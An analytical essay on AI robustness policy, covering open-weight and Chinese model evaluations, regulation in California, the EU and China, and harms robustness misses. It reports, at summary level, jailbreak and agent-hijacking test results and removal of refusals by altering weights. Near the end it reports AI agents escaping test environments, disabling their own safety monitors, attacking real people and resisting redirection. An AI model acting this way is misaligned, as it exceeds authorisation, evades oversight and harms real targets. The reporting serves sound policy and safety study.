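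Critics fear capture, in which an industry gains so much influence over its overseers that they begin to serve it. This can happen without bribery, and even while the overseers sincerely believe they are being reasonable. An examiner who shares an office with a company's engineers may come to see problems as they do, and may hope to work there one day. An institute that depends on companies to lend it models may soften a report so that it can borrow the next one.

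Close contact is poor evidence of capture, since good oversight also requires it. What happens after an evaluator reports bad news is more informative. If the developer can end the contract, withdraw access or delete a paragraph, the evaluator lacks independence when it is most needed. A law could remove those powers by guaranteeing access for a fixed term, paying evaluators from a fund that all developers contribute to, and giving evaluators the right to publish after a short delay for repairs. Companies could still share their expertise.

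The pledges by Anthropic and OpenAI will be easier to judge once an embedded evaluator has published a finding that the company disputes and has continued to work inside the company afterward.

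## What part does robustness play in disputes over Chinese and open-weight models?

Anyone can download and alter an open-weight model, and Chinese companies publish several of the most capable ones. The filters on a company's servers have no effect on copies that run elsewhere. American officials cite weak robustness as a reason to avoid these Chinese models. They often mix the complaint that Chinese developers build poor safeguards with the separate complaint that no developer can enforce safeguards on a model after releasing its weights.

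### Safeguards on a model that anyone can alter

A company that runs its own model can screen requests, look for patterns of misuse, close accounts and fix weaknesses after release. A developer that publishes the weights can't do any of this for copies that other people run. The downloaded model is still trained to refuse some requests, but anyone with the weights can change them until it stops refusing. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) makes this point about open-weight models in general, including those that resist jailbreaks well.

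The formula for adversarial risk has to change too. In the original version, an attacker could alter the input x by some d from the permitted set D, while the model f stayed fixed. With open weights, the attacker can also replace f with an altered model g, chosen from the set M of all versions they can afford to make:

max over g in M of E[ max over d in D of L(g(x + d), y) ]

An attacker can leave the model unchanged at no cost, so M includes f and the risk can't be lower than before. With an unlimited budget, M would also include a model the attacker trained from scratch to do harm, and the original developer's work would make no difference. A claim that an open model is robust therefore needs to specify a budget, such as $1,000 of computing.

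Developers can make models harder to alter in harmful ways. In 2025, researchers from the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI and UK AISI removed texts about dangerous biology from the training data of some small models. Another 10,000 steps of training on such texts gave the models little knowledge of the subject, though they could still use dangerous information that a user supplied. Filtering training data can keep knowledge of a narrow subject out of a model, but removing hacking skills from a model that has to be good at programming would be much harder.

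### What CAISI found

The AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, gives the results of CAISI's first large comparison. CAISI ran three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

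CAISI also tested agents, models that carry out tasks with tools such as email. Agents based on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times more likely than the American ones to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

CAISI's results for GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026, were more mixed. The testers made 30 clearly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks, and GLM-5.2 refused most of them even when the testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. None of the public hijacking attacks succeeded. But GLM-5.2 never refused any of ten tasks that involved building a working exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw, when no malicious purpose was stated. It also answered sensitive biological questions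 much more often than the American models did.

In July, CAISI and UK AISI tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, shortly before the planned release of its weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the first evaluation a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, by a former State Department official, goes further and proposes that CAISI's tests become the basis for standards and then for restrictions on Chinese models. The official also recalls that CAISI tested an earlier DeepSeek model within a week of its release, but that the results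 went unpublished for months because the Commerce Department's leaders were indecisive.

One precedent in the proposal, the department's 2024 ban on antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky, needed no robustness tests. The department banned the software because Russian law could compel the company to cooperate with the intelligence services. If the department can restrict a Chinese model on the same grounds, its test results will mostly serve to persuade allies and judges. Just Security acknowledges that a ban without published evidence would look arbitrary to them, and that nobody can recall weights already downloaded.

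### Objections to the measurements and to the framing

Critics objected to the choice of American models. MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* (2025) points out that xAI's Grok was missing. The omission doesn't affect the 94% figure for DeepSeek, but it weakens any conclusion about American AI as a whole. FAR.AI later found Grok 4.5 by far the easiest of four American models to jailbreak, so including Grok might have narrowed the gap between the countries.

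The difference between open and closed systems affects the measurements. In the GLM-5.2 safeguard tests, CAISI left the American companies' filters on, as ordinary customers would find them. It ran the Chinese models on its own servers without added filters, as someone who had downloaded them would. CAISI explains this choice and warns that Z.ai's own online service might have given different results. The comparison is a fair test of what an attacker can easily get, but it can't show which company trained its model better. CAISI could have separated the effects of training from those of the filters by also running the safeguard tests on the versions of the American models it used to measure capabilities, which had the outer filters switched off.

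This objection is weaker against the hijacking results. Someone who wants help with a crime can alter an open model, so its refusals are a weak barrier. But a shop that uses the model to answer customers' emails has no reason to make it easier to hijack. The model's resistance to hijacking therefore remains useful after the shop downloads it, and the shop can also add filters.

Other complaints concern only the framing. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford calls the 2025 evaluation a "political hit piece" and says it contains no evidence of backdoors or stolen data. He takes his facts from the evaluation but disputes the conclusions officials drew from it. He is right that a model that is easy to hijack is different from one built to spy, and Lutnick's phrase "adversary AI" blurs the two. But an agent hijacked into handing over a company's passwords harms the company even if its developer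 never intended it to.

CAISI's later work also weakens the charge of bias. In 2025, CAISI found that an American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. But when CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, it found that model cheaper than its American counterpart on five of seven benchmarks. It also published its rule for choosing the counterpart, and had committed to the benchmarks before seeing the results.

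The 2025 evaluation also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. Propaganda is usually separate from robustness, but the two can overlap. Just Security cites the security company CrowdStrike, which found that politically sensitive topics in a prompt made DeepSeek-R1 up to 50% more likely to write code with severe vulnerabilities. If the usual rate were 20%, for example, it could rise to 30%. A programmer would call that a robustness failure whatever its cause, because the topic should not affect whether the code is safe.

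### China's own rules

The Chinese government also treats robustness as a safety problem. TC260, a national standards committee on cybersecurity, published an AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024. The risks it lists include adversarial attacks, and changing conditions or malicious interference that can make AI systems perform worse and reach wrong decisions. A second version, published in September 2025, added risks from open models, including that their flaws could spread to products built on them and that criminals could use them to train malicious models. Both versions are guidance and carry no penalties.

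TC260's technical requirements for chatbots and similar services are much more exact. A document from February 2024, which later formed the basis of a national standard, sets these pass marks:

| Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Answers to a sample of at least 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | At most 5% refused |

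China has therefore set pass marks for both harmful answers and needless refusals, while the EU's Article 15 sets none. A weapons expert would consider the limits loose, since a model could answer one forbidden question in 20 and still pass. The limits also apply more to ordinary questions than to determined attacks.

The tests are political as well as technical. The first category of unacceptable content covers violations of "core socialist values", while the questions a model should answer include some about China's political system and history. A developer therefore can't just train its model to stay silent on these subjects, which gives it a strong incentive to train the model to give the official view. A model that keeps to that view under pressure performs as Chinese regulators intend, but CAISI counts the same behaviour as a defect.

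These requirements cover services offered to the public in mainland China. A Chinese company can meet some of them with filters on its own servers, but a user abroad who downloads the weights gets the model without those filters.

### Who answers for an altered model?

California's legislature tried to settle this in 2024 with SB 1047. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent these models, and altered versions of them, from causing critical harms, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Responsibility would have passed to whoever altered the model only if they spent more than $10 million and used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Developers would also have needed the ability to shut down the copies of a model that they controlled, but not other copies.

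Suppose a developer publishes a covered model, and a gang spends $50,000 to remove its refusals and then uses it to attack a power grid. The developer would have had to show that it took reasonable care before publication. Supporters thought this was fair, because the developer could foresee the alteration and had chosen to publish. Critics such as the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li warned that companies would keep their models closed in response, leaving universities and start-ups with less to build on.

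Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which kept the published safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protections but dropped the shutdown requirement and the duty of care for altered versions. In the power grid example, the developer would have to follow its published plan and report serious incidents, but it would not be responsible under SB 53 for the gang's changes.

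SB 53's strictest duties also apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was $105 million, according to CAISI, though it had doubled every year since 2022. At that revenue, Z.ai would not have to publish a safety plan under SB 53, however powerful its models were.

The EU's AI Act exempts providers of free and open-source general-purpose models from some documentation requirements, but providers of open models with systemic risk have the same duties as providers of closed ones. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, someone who modifies a model generally becomes responsible as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original, or 10²⁵ operations for a model that took 3 × 10²⁵. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so someone who does it generally wouldn't become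 responsible as a provider.

California's SB 1047 and the EU guidelines both judged an alteration by its size, which is a poor guide to its danger. Under the California bill, a company that spent $12 million teaching a model Finnish could have become responsible for it, while the original developer would have remained responsible for the model that the gang spent $50,000 altering. Lawmakers probably chose size because it is easy to measure before anything goes wrong.

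The case against strict duties is that they favour closed providers. Anthropic can meet a demand for better safeguards by adding a classifier to its servers, but a university that publishes weights can't add one to the copies other people run. Large companies can also afford more lawyers. The case against an exemption for open weights is that it would exempt the models whose safeguards are easiest to remove, and a company could escape its duties by publishing its weights. Companies have commercial interests on both sides. Closed developers would face less competition under strict rules, while Nvidia, whose chief executive Jensen Huang defends the use of excellent open models, sells the chips that run them.

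A better rule for open models would be based on what they can do after someone has tried to remove their safeguards. Biden's order took a similar approach by disregarding safeguards when classifying models, which makes sense for weights that anyone can alter. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, it trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and concluded that even this version stayed below its threshold for high risk. Because OpenAI wanted to publish the model, an outside tester should repeat this kind of work. The test also has to leave a margin for better methods of alteration, because a developer can't withdraw the weights if someone invents one later.

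### How many months behind?

According to The Decoder, the security experts who protested the Fable 5 restriction also warned that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind the best American ones. Whether they were right depends on how one measures the gap.

CAISI uses a method from educational testing. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, then estimates a capability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task. The chance of success is

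1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI then converts θ into a score on which every 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of success were about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, the formula predicts that GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

To convert this into months, CAISI looks for an earlier American model with a similar score. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, this was GPT-5, released about eight months earlier. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, the model appeared to match American models only two months old. CAISI's figure is more trustworthy because CAISI fixed its benchmarks in advance and some were private, so DeepSeek could not have trained its model on those.

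Other estimates are similar. The research organisation Epoch AI calculated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. CAISI's comparisons imply that GLM-5.2 trails by about six months in general ability and four in cyber operations.

An average score can hide differences in the abilities that matter most. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97% on one set of mathematics problems, close to GPT-5.5's 100%, but only about 32% on a set of hacking challenges where GPT-5.5 scored 71%. Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 at developing exploits, but in 41 tasks it never achieved the most serious outcome, the ability to run arbitrary code on the target. The most capable models achieved this in 20 tasks on average.

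Kimi K3 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended businesses on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. If that success rate held and attempts were independent, an attacker who made ten attempts would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. Nobody can limit how many attempts an attacker makes with a downloaded model. But the simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success against a real company would probably be rarer.

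Open models that are four to eight months behind would not catch up during an 18-day restriction, so the gap doesn't make such a restriction pointless. It is a much better argument against permanent controls. Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic’s model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026) compares them with American limits on exporting strong encryption in the 1990s, which failed once encryption was freely available around the world. It notes that leading AI models are harder to spread, because their developers keep the weights and the models usually need data-centre hardware.

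### Allies without access

Foreign governments learned in June that an American order could cut off their hospitals and power companies from Mythos 5, along with everyone else. About 150 organisations in more than 15 countries had been using it to look for flaws in critical systems, according to Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème*. Britain asked for an exemption from the ban, and Washington refused.

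The shutdown came days before a G7 summit in Évian, France. President Emmanuel Macron warned that France would not buy models if "overnight, you can just flip the switch", DW reported. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for broad access to American models. Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesman, said that emergency measures must not discriminate against partners and that the episode showed why Europe needed more technological sovereignty (Techzine's *EU investigates control directive of Anthropic AI models*). The EU's digital commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, objected that Europe was an economic opportunity, not a security risk, according to News.at's *EU-Kommission kritisiert US-Sperre für KI-Modelle* (2026).

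Delegates discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners", either countries or companies, access to the most advanced models (The Straits Times, *G-7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access to cutting-edge US AI models*). They reached no agreement, and Clubic observes that Washington would still define "trusted partner" status and could revoke it. When Lutnick lifted the controls, he reserved the right to reimpose them (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

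Access to models for testing has also become less certain. In September, Anthropic reportedly excluded UK AISI from pre-release testing of Mythos 5.1 but let similar American organisations take part. British officials feared a "wider protectionist shift", according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Anthropic had not explained its decision. UK AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, so this may not be a general trend. If it is, British officials will have to rely on American evidence to judge some American models, while they can download and test Chinese open-weight models themselves.

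European researchers disagree about what to do. Some quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* want large joint investments in European models. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute doubts that Europe can compete, and would secure access through contracts backed by credible trade threats. A contract might not have helped in June, when Anthropic had to obey its own government regardless of what it had promised customers, so Europe would have to rely mainly on the trade threats.

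Open weights offer partial protection against losing access to a model. A French water company that downloads a Chinese model can keep using it whatever Washington or Beijing decides, because nobody can revoke a downloaded copy. For the same reason, nobody can stop a criminal from using one. The company would have to accept a less capable model and test and filter it at its own expense. It would also depend on someone publishing a better one later, and Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen warns against counting on commercial companies to keep publishing open models.

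## Which harms does a robustness requirement leave out?

People who argue about jailbreaks and open weights disagree over whether a model keeps doing what its developer or a government wants. They assume the task is worth doing. In Michigan, a system called MIDAS wrongly flagged more than 20,000 cases as unemployment benefit fraud. It would have counted as robust if it had made these accusations at the same rate in every office and every year. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes one of the accused, Brian Russell, who had to file for bankruptcy and waited two years for the state to clear him.

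By the same logic, a fraud detector that always wrongly accuses 8% of honest claimants is as robust as one that always wrongly accuses 0.1%. A program that chose job applicants at random would be more robust than any real recruitment program, because no odd CV layout or hidden instruction could change its success rate.

Machine learning makes it easy to preserve a bad function without noticing. Engineers check conventional software against a written specification, but Kroll and Berzins (2022) point out in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems* that a learning system's specification is usually implicit in its data and training objective. If a benefits office trains a fraud detector on the cases its inspectors pursued, and they mostly pursued immigrants, then suspecting immigrants becomes part of the function that a robustness test is meant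 to preserve.

### What the duty reaches

The EU's AI Act shows the gaps clearly because it puts robustness in one article and most other duties elsewhere. The table compares Article 15, including its paragraph on cybersecurity, with the European Commission's *Article 9* on risk management, *Article 10* on data, *Article 14* on human oversight and *Article 27* on fundamental rights. These articles cover high-risk systems, while Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models.

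| Failure | Example | Does the robustness duty reach it? | Other duties in the Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random fault | A sensor on a hospital monitor fails | Yes | Risk management (Article 9) |
| Distribution shift | A clinic buys a new type of scanner | Probably, through the duty to perform consistently | Data suited to the place of use (Article 10) |
| Outside attack | A hacker tampers with training data | Yes, as cybersecurity | Risk management (Article 9) |
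| Misuse by an authorised user | A police officer runs a face search with a photo he knows is unsuitable | Mostly no | Foreseeable misuse (Article 9), human oversight (Article 14) |
| Harm when the system works as intended | A fraud detector copies inspectors' prejudices | No | Bias checks (Article 10), rights assessments by some users (Article 27) |
| A system that never worked | A program marks exams no better than chance | No, but Article 15 separately requires accuracy | Risk management (Article 9) |
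| A model's own unauthorised actions | An agent attacks a real company during a test | Unclear | Oversight of high-risk systems (Article 14), systemic-risk duties (Article 55) |
| Effects on labour, markets or public life | An insurer replaces its claims staff | No | Notice to workers, and possibly Article 55 |

The cybersecurity paragraph leaves out authorised users because it covers only "unauthorised third parties". Raji and colleagues cite records showing that Las Vegas police used "non-suitable" images in almost half of their facial recognition searches in one year. The officers were authorised to use the system. The Act's general duty to cope with errors might cover an officer who uploads a blurred photo by mistake, but probably not one who knows the photo is useless. Article 14 normally requires two people to confirm a biometric identification before anyone acts on it, but lawmakers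 can waive this for the police if they consider it disproportionate.

Article 9 is the broadest of these duties. Providers must look for foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, in both intended use and foreseeable misuse. This could cover the Las Vegas officers as well as the biased fraud detector. But the article applies only to risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information, which excludes most effects on jobs. It also allows any remaining risk that is judged "acceptable", and for most of the listed uses the provider makes that judgment first.

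Much of the Act concerns data and people. Schnitzer and colleagues derived a list of 40 AI-specific sources of risk from Articles 9 to 15. They put 10 under technical weaknesses and cybersecurity, 17 under data, and 13 under the way people understand, use and supervise a system. A company that worked only on robustness and security could leave most of the list untouched. The proportions depend on how finely they divided each subject, since the list has separate entries for a bad data source and a bad way of collecting data. The requirements they classed as AI-related don't explicitly address emergent behaviour, which appears without a developer having planned it.

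Article 14 requires human oversight as a backstop for risks that remain after a provider has met the other requirements. Kroll and Berzins warn that people who supervise automated systems are often ineffective, because constant alarms tire them and their skills fade without practice. Raji and colleagues describe an algorithm that Idaho used to set limits on Medicaid assistance for people with disabilities. Its developers had discarded two-thirds of their records because of errors. Human review gave claimants little protection, because the officials who reviewed appeals let the algorithm's results stand, saying it was "beyond my authority and my expertise" to question them.

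Organisations that use a system are also partly responsible for addressing harm from its intended use. Article 27 requires some of them to assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before they start using it. The European Commission's *Recital 96* lists public bodies, private providers of public services, and certain others such as banks and insurers. A supermarket chain that screens applicants with a recruitment program is not on that list. It would have to tell its workers before using a high-risk system in the workplace, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. Telling them doesn't protect their jobs, though national labour law may offer more protection.

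### Systems that never worked

Much of the debate about AI takes for granted that the systems work. Raji and colleagues call this the functionality assumption. For example, people who worry that a hiring program is biased, opaque or easy to hack often assume that it can at least identify good employees.

To test the assumption, they selected 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which a technology sold as AI or data-driven had failed and caused harm. They sorted the causes into ten kinds, in four groups:

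- Impossible tasks, where no data could support the prediction, either in principle or in practice.
- Engineering failures, which include bad design, careless execution and missing safety features.
- Failures after deployment, from a lack of robustness, deliberate attacks or unexpected ways of using the system.
- Communication failures, where a seller invents a product's abilities or sells it for a purpose it can't serve.

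Robustness and attacks are two of the ten kinds of failure, but the paper doesn't count the cases of each kind, so it doesn't show what share of the harm they cause. The cases also came from a list that journalists helped compile, so newsworthy failures are probably overrepresented. The study is still good evidence that a regulator who tested only for robustness would miss many kinds of failure.

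One of its cases concerns English exams in Britain. After a BBC programme exposed cheating, the testing company ETS used voice recognition to find candidates who had sent someone else to take the test. It classified 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid, and the Home Office began cancelling the visas of people with invalid results. Experts' estimates of the error rate ranged from 1% to 30%. If those rates apply to the invalid results, the system was wrong about 340 to 10,200 tests. A robustness test could have established whether background noise changed the results, but it would not have revealed the problem Raji and colleagues emphasise, that the people in charge put far more effort into catching cheats than into protecting honest students.

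Raji and colleagues also criticise the OECD for naming robustness in its principles without mentioning basic functionality. This is a little unfair, since Principle 1.4 says that systems should function appropriately in normal use. But the principle gives no test for that, and a vendor could endorse it without checking that its product works.

The criticism applies to work on fairness too. Audits of American hiring tools often check whether a tool meets the four-fifths rule, under which each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Raji and colleagues found that these audits rarely mention whether the tool's predictions are valid. A program that tossed a coin for each applicant would pass easily, because it would select about half of every group.

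One official report, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), reproduces the taxonomy in its discussion of malfunctions. Raji and colleagues also argue that American consumer law already covers many useless products. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a misleading claim without proving that the seller meant to deceive, so it can pursue a company that advertises an impossible prediction even if the company's software never crashes.

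### Safety and the setting of use

A phishing email may be an ordinary message telling an employee that a deadline is close and asking her to open an attachment. Only the attachment is harmful. A model that writes the email doesn't have access to the attachment, so it can't tell whether a fraudster or a project manager is asking for the email. In *AI safety is not a model property*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) conclude that the only way to make a model refuse to write phishing emails is to make it refuse to write any emails.

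The fraudster in this example doesn't need a jailbreak, because his request breaks no rule. A model with perfectly robust safeguards would be just as useful to him. Narayanan and Kapoor would put most defences where the attacks arrive, such as email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses. They would also judge a model by the harm it makes possible beyond what other tools already allow, as Anthropic later did when it defended Fable 5. They suspect that people believe a model can be safe in itself because the idea is convenient. If it were true, a company could certify a model before release, and a court could hold the company liable only when that guarantee failed.

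They limit their claim mainly to misuse, and they accept that some material, such as sexual images of children, is harmful whatever anyone does with it, so a model should refuse to produce it. They also see a possible advantage in closed models, because a company can look for patterns across an account's requests.

Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replies in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful. The two positions are closer than the papers' titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor list exceptions and don't call model safeguards useless. The disagreement is mostly about how many exceptions there are.

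Model robustness probably matters for more harms now than it did in 2024. Narayanan and Kapoor judged then that open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws, but Kimi K3 has since completed a simulated attack on a company network. An agent that carries out a whole attack also has much more context than a model that writes one email, including the fact that it is stealing passwords, so a refusal could rest on better information. That context still may not show whether the network's owner hired the person giving the orders. The US government dealt with that problem in June 2026 by restoring access to Mythos 5 first for a list of approved users, a safeguard outside the model.

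### Did anyone say robustness was enough?

Engineers can fairly reply that they never claimed robustness was all of safety, and most general policy texts also treat it as only one part. The EU's 2019 guidelines made robustness part of one of seven requirements, and NIST lists fairness under its own heading. The international scientific report also covers systemic risks such as job losses and market concentration, according to the summary in the Centre for Future Generations' *We have no Science of safe AI*.

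Definitions of safety can leave out the same harms too. Higham separates safety from robustness but defines safety as fulfilling "functional requirements to operate reliably". If a state required a system to flag as many suspected frauds as possible, a reliable system could meet this definition while accusing thousands of honest people. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) finds no consensus on which research topics belong to the field. Without one, it is hard to say who has responsibility for the harms that robustness leaves out.

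Critics worry less about definitions than about how officials spend their time. They fear that officials who focus on spectacular attacks will have less time for wrongful benefit decisions and biased hiring. When Britain hosted an international AI summit in November 2023, AlgoSoc (2023), a research programme on algorithms and public values, said in an opinion piece that the debate had taken a wrong turn towards "safety washing", and blamed the focus on "frontier models", the most capable general systems.

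Recent history gives this worry some support, since Britain and the United States shifted away from bias as they turned towards attackers. But they had political reasons, so the shift is weak evidence that one kind of work displaced the other. The EU is also a counterexample. Schnitzer and colleagues classed 11 of the data requirements in Article 10 as directly concerned with AI risks, compared with six in Article 15. Budgets would provide better evidence, for instance if an agency moved staff from discrimination cases to jailbreak testing while its legal duties stayed the same.

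The two kinds of work can also support each other. Biden's order included discriminatory outputs among the flaws that red-teaming should find. One team could therefore test whether a benefits chatbot follows hidden instructions and whether it gives immigrants worse advice, but only if someone put both tests on its list.

### When nobody attacks the model

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments and attacked the AI company Hugging Face (CNA, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*). On 4 August, UK AISI disclosed that agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had taken unauthorised actions during its security tests, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI Agents Implicated in New Security Breaches* (2026). Muncaster (2026) reported in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*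 that the targets included "real people and organizations".

Less than a week before UK AISI's disclosure, FAR.AI reported finding no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.6 Sol. The two results are compatible, because a jailbreak test doesn't cover harmful actions that no user asked for. In UK AISI's test of Mythos 5, the testers had authorised an attack on a simulated network, but the model went beyond what they had authorised and targeted a real person. Better resistance to jailbreaks would not have prevented this, because nobody was trying to get past a safeguard.

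Companies and officials drew different conclusions. The Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic's internal review found Mythos 5 hard to redirect after it started its attack, even when the company pointed out that real developers were involved. Anthropic said its newer models were less likely to behave this way. The company also said it was changing its training after another of its models sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website. OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. After a report that AI agents had tried to hack one of its websites, Canada's government said it saw no sign that they had compromised its systems. President Trump urged the industry to police itself.

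The Associated Press also reports that industry critics blamed many of the incidents on the companies' own security lapses. If the critics are right, part of the remedy is to isolate test environments properly, which Narayanan and Kapoor would count as a defence outside the model. O'Keefe's position allows for defences inside the model, such as Anthropic's change in training. The two kinds of defence are compatible, and a company with only one would be relying on it never to fail.

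Whether these incidents are failures of robustness is debatable. The broad definition covers them, since an agent that escapes a simulation it was supposed to stay in has not performed as intended in unplanned conditions. The narrower tests that governments and companies use for jailbreaks do not cover them. Raji and colleagues wrote in 2022 that fears of losing control of an AI agent were extremely premature because they presupposed that the systems worked. That judgment now looks wrong, though their argument still applies to a fraud detector that accuses the wrong people.

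### What a broader requirement would cost

A regulator could extend the robustness requirement to cover more of the harms in the table. Some additions would take little extra work. For example, a tester can check for unequal errors by reusing the cases from an accuracy test and comparing the results by group, provided that someone has recorded each person's group.

Human oversight costs much more to test. *Article 14* requires a system's design to help supervisors understand its limits and decide when to disregard it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that they should also remain aware of their tendency to trust its outputs too much. An inspector could check that a hospital had given its nurses a training course, but this wouldn't establish that they notice mistakes. For that, she could plant wrong recommendations among real ones,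 under controlled conditions, and count how many the nurses reject. If the true rate is about 80% and she wants to measure it to within five percentage points with 95% confidence, she needs

1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05² ≈ 246

planted errors. The nurses would become unusually alert if errors were common, so she might plant one in every 20 cases, which makes 4,920 cases in all. At 40 cases a day, one nurse would need 123 working days. The result would apply to that hospital and that version of the software. A computer could run a robustness test on the same number of scans with nobody watching.

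Unauthorised actions are hard to rule out by testing because they may be rare. By the 3/n rule, a developer that wanted 95% confidence that an agent exceeds its instructions in fewer than one task in 10,000 would need about 30,000 independent runs without an incident. Each run might take hours, and the result would cover only tasks of the kind tested. Effects on employment are even harder to test before a sale, since they depend on how many firms buy the system and what they do with their staff.

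If lawmakers put all of this under "robustness", a company could report a good result on noisy images and claim to have met a duty that also covers discrimination and jobs. Separate duties make that harder, but the ones without a practical test are easy to neglect. Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and probability thresholds they define in advance, which works for a scanner's error rate but much less well for a supervisor's judgment. For the duties that are hardest to test, regulators could rely more on incident reports and inspections after release, but people like Brian Russell would then be harmed before anyone had evidence of the harm.

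## Whom does a robust system protect, and from whom?

If Brian Russell had found a way to make Michigan's fraud detector clear him, its engineers would have had to treat him as an attacker. Fixing the weakness would have made the system more robust without saving him from bankruptcy. *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Albert, Penney and colleagues, 2020) argues that this problem is common. The people a system monitors may have good reasons to attack it, so hardening the system strengthens whoever runs it.

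### Facial recognition and the people it watches

Police officers could always compare one face at a time with a photograph, but machine learning lets a police force do this for a whole crowd. Albert and colleagues borrow the word "legibility" from James C. Scott, who used it to describe how states turned complicated local customs into standard records that a central office could monitor. Facial recognition makes marchers legible in this sense by turning camera footage of them into a list of names.

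Employers, landlords and police usually use facial recognition on people who have less power than they do and often can't opt out. Clearview AI, which collects faces from the public internet, required people to send it a picture of their government identification to opt out. People who can't refuse a system or vote on it may try to fool it. The software can't distinguish a masked protester from a masked bank robber, so a defence that works against one also works against the other.

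Suppose 500 people wear masks at a march and two of them are wanted robbers. If a defence raised a face recognition system's success rate on masked faces from 20% to 80%, the system would identify, on average, about one more robber and 299 more of the other marchers.

Albert and colleagues describe three attacks that people could use for good ends. Membership inference reveals whether a particular photo was in a model's training data, which could help someone learn whether she can sue the company that used it. Small changes to an image can stop software from detecting a face, so a photographer could publish pictures of a protest without exposing the people in them. Model inversion extracts hidden information from a model. If a lender won't explain its decisions, an attack on its model may be one of the few ways to learn whether those decisions depend on race.

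Hardening can also lead to more invasive surveillance. In a scenario invented by Albert and colleagues, a state scans faces at a peaceful protest and the dissidents put on masks. The state adopts software that recognises partly covered faces, so they switch to clothing with patterns that confuse it, and later to specially printed glasses. The state then identifies people by their irises or the way they walk instead. Most of the techniques come from published research. An engineer could work on any one of the state's defences and see it as ordinary security work.

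Albert and colleagues want vendors to turn away governments with poor human rights records and to refuse to harden systems against protesters. They also suggest that products should record how customers use them and what attacks they encounter. This could backfire, because a record of attacks on a government's cameras would also help the government find the people who tried to avoid them. Albert and colleagues took these ideas from the commercial spyware industry, where they admit that voluntary measures have had limited success in preventing abuse.

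### What researchers said about their own work

In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, required authors to describe the broader impact of their work, including possible harms. *Adversarial for Good?* (Albert, Delano and colleagues, 2021) used these statements to study the values of researchers who work on attacks and defences. A search of the titles of all 1,918 accepted papers for words such as "robust" and "attack" found 154 matches. Of these, 91 dealt with attempts to interfere with a model, and 88 of those had an impact statement. All four authors assessed the 16 papers that the conference had singled out for distinction. Two authors assessed each of the other papers, and they settled disagreements by discussion.

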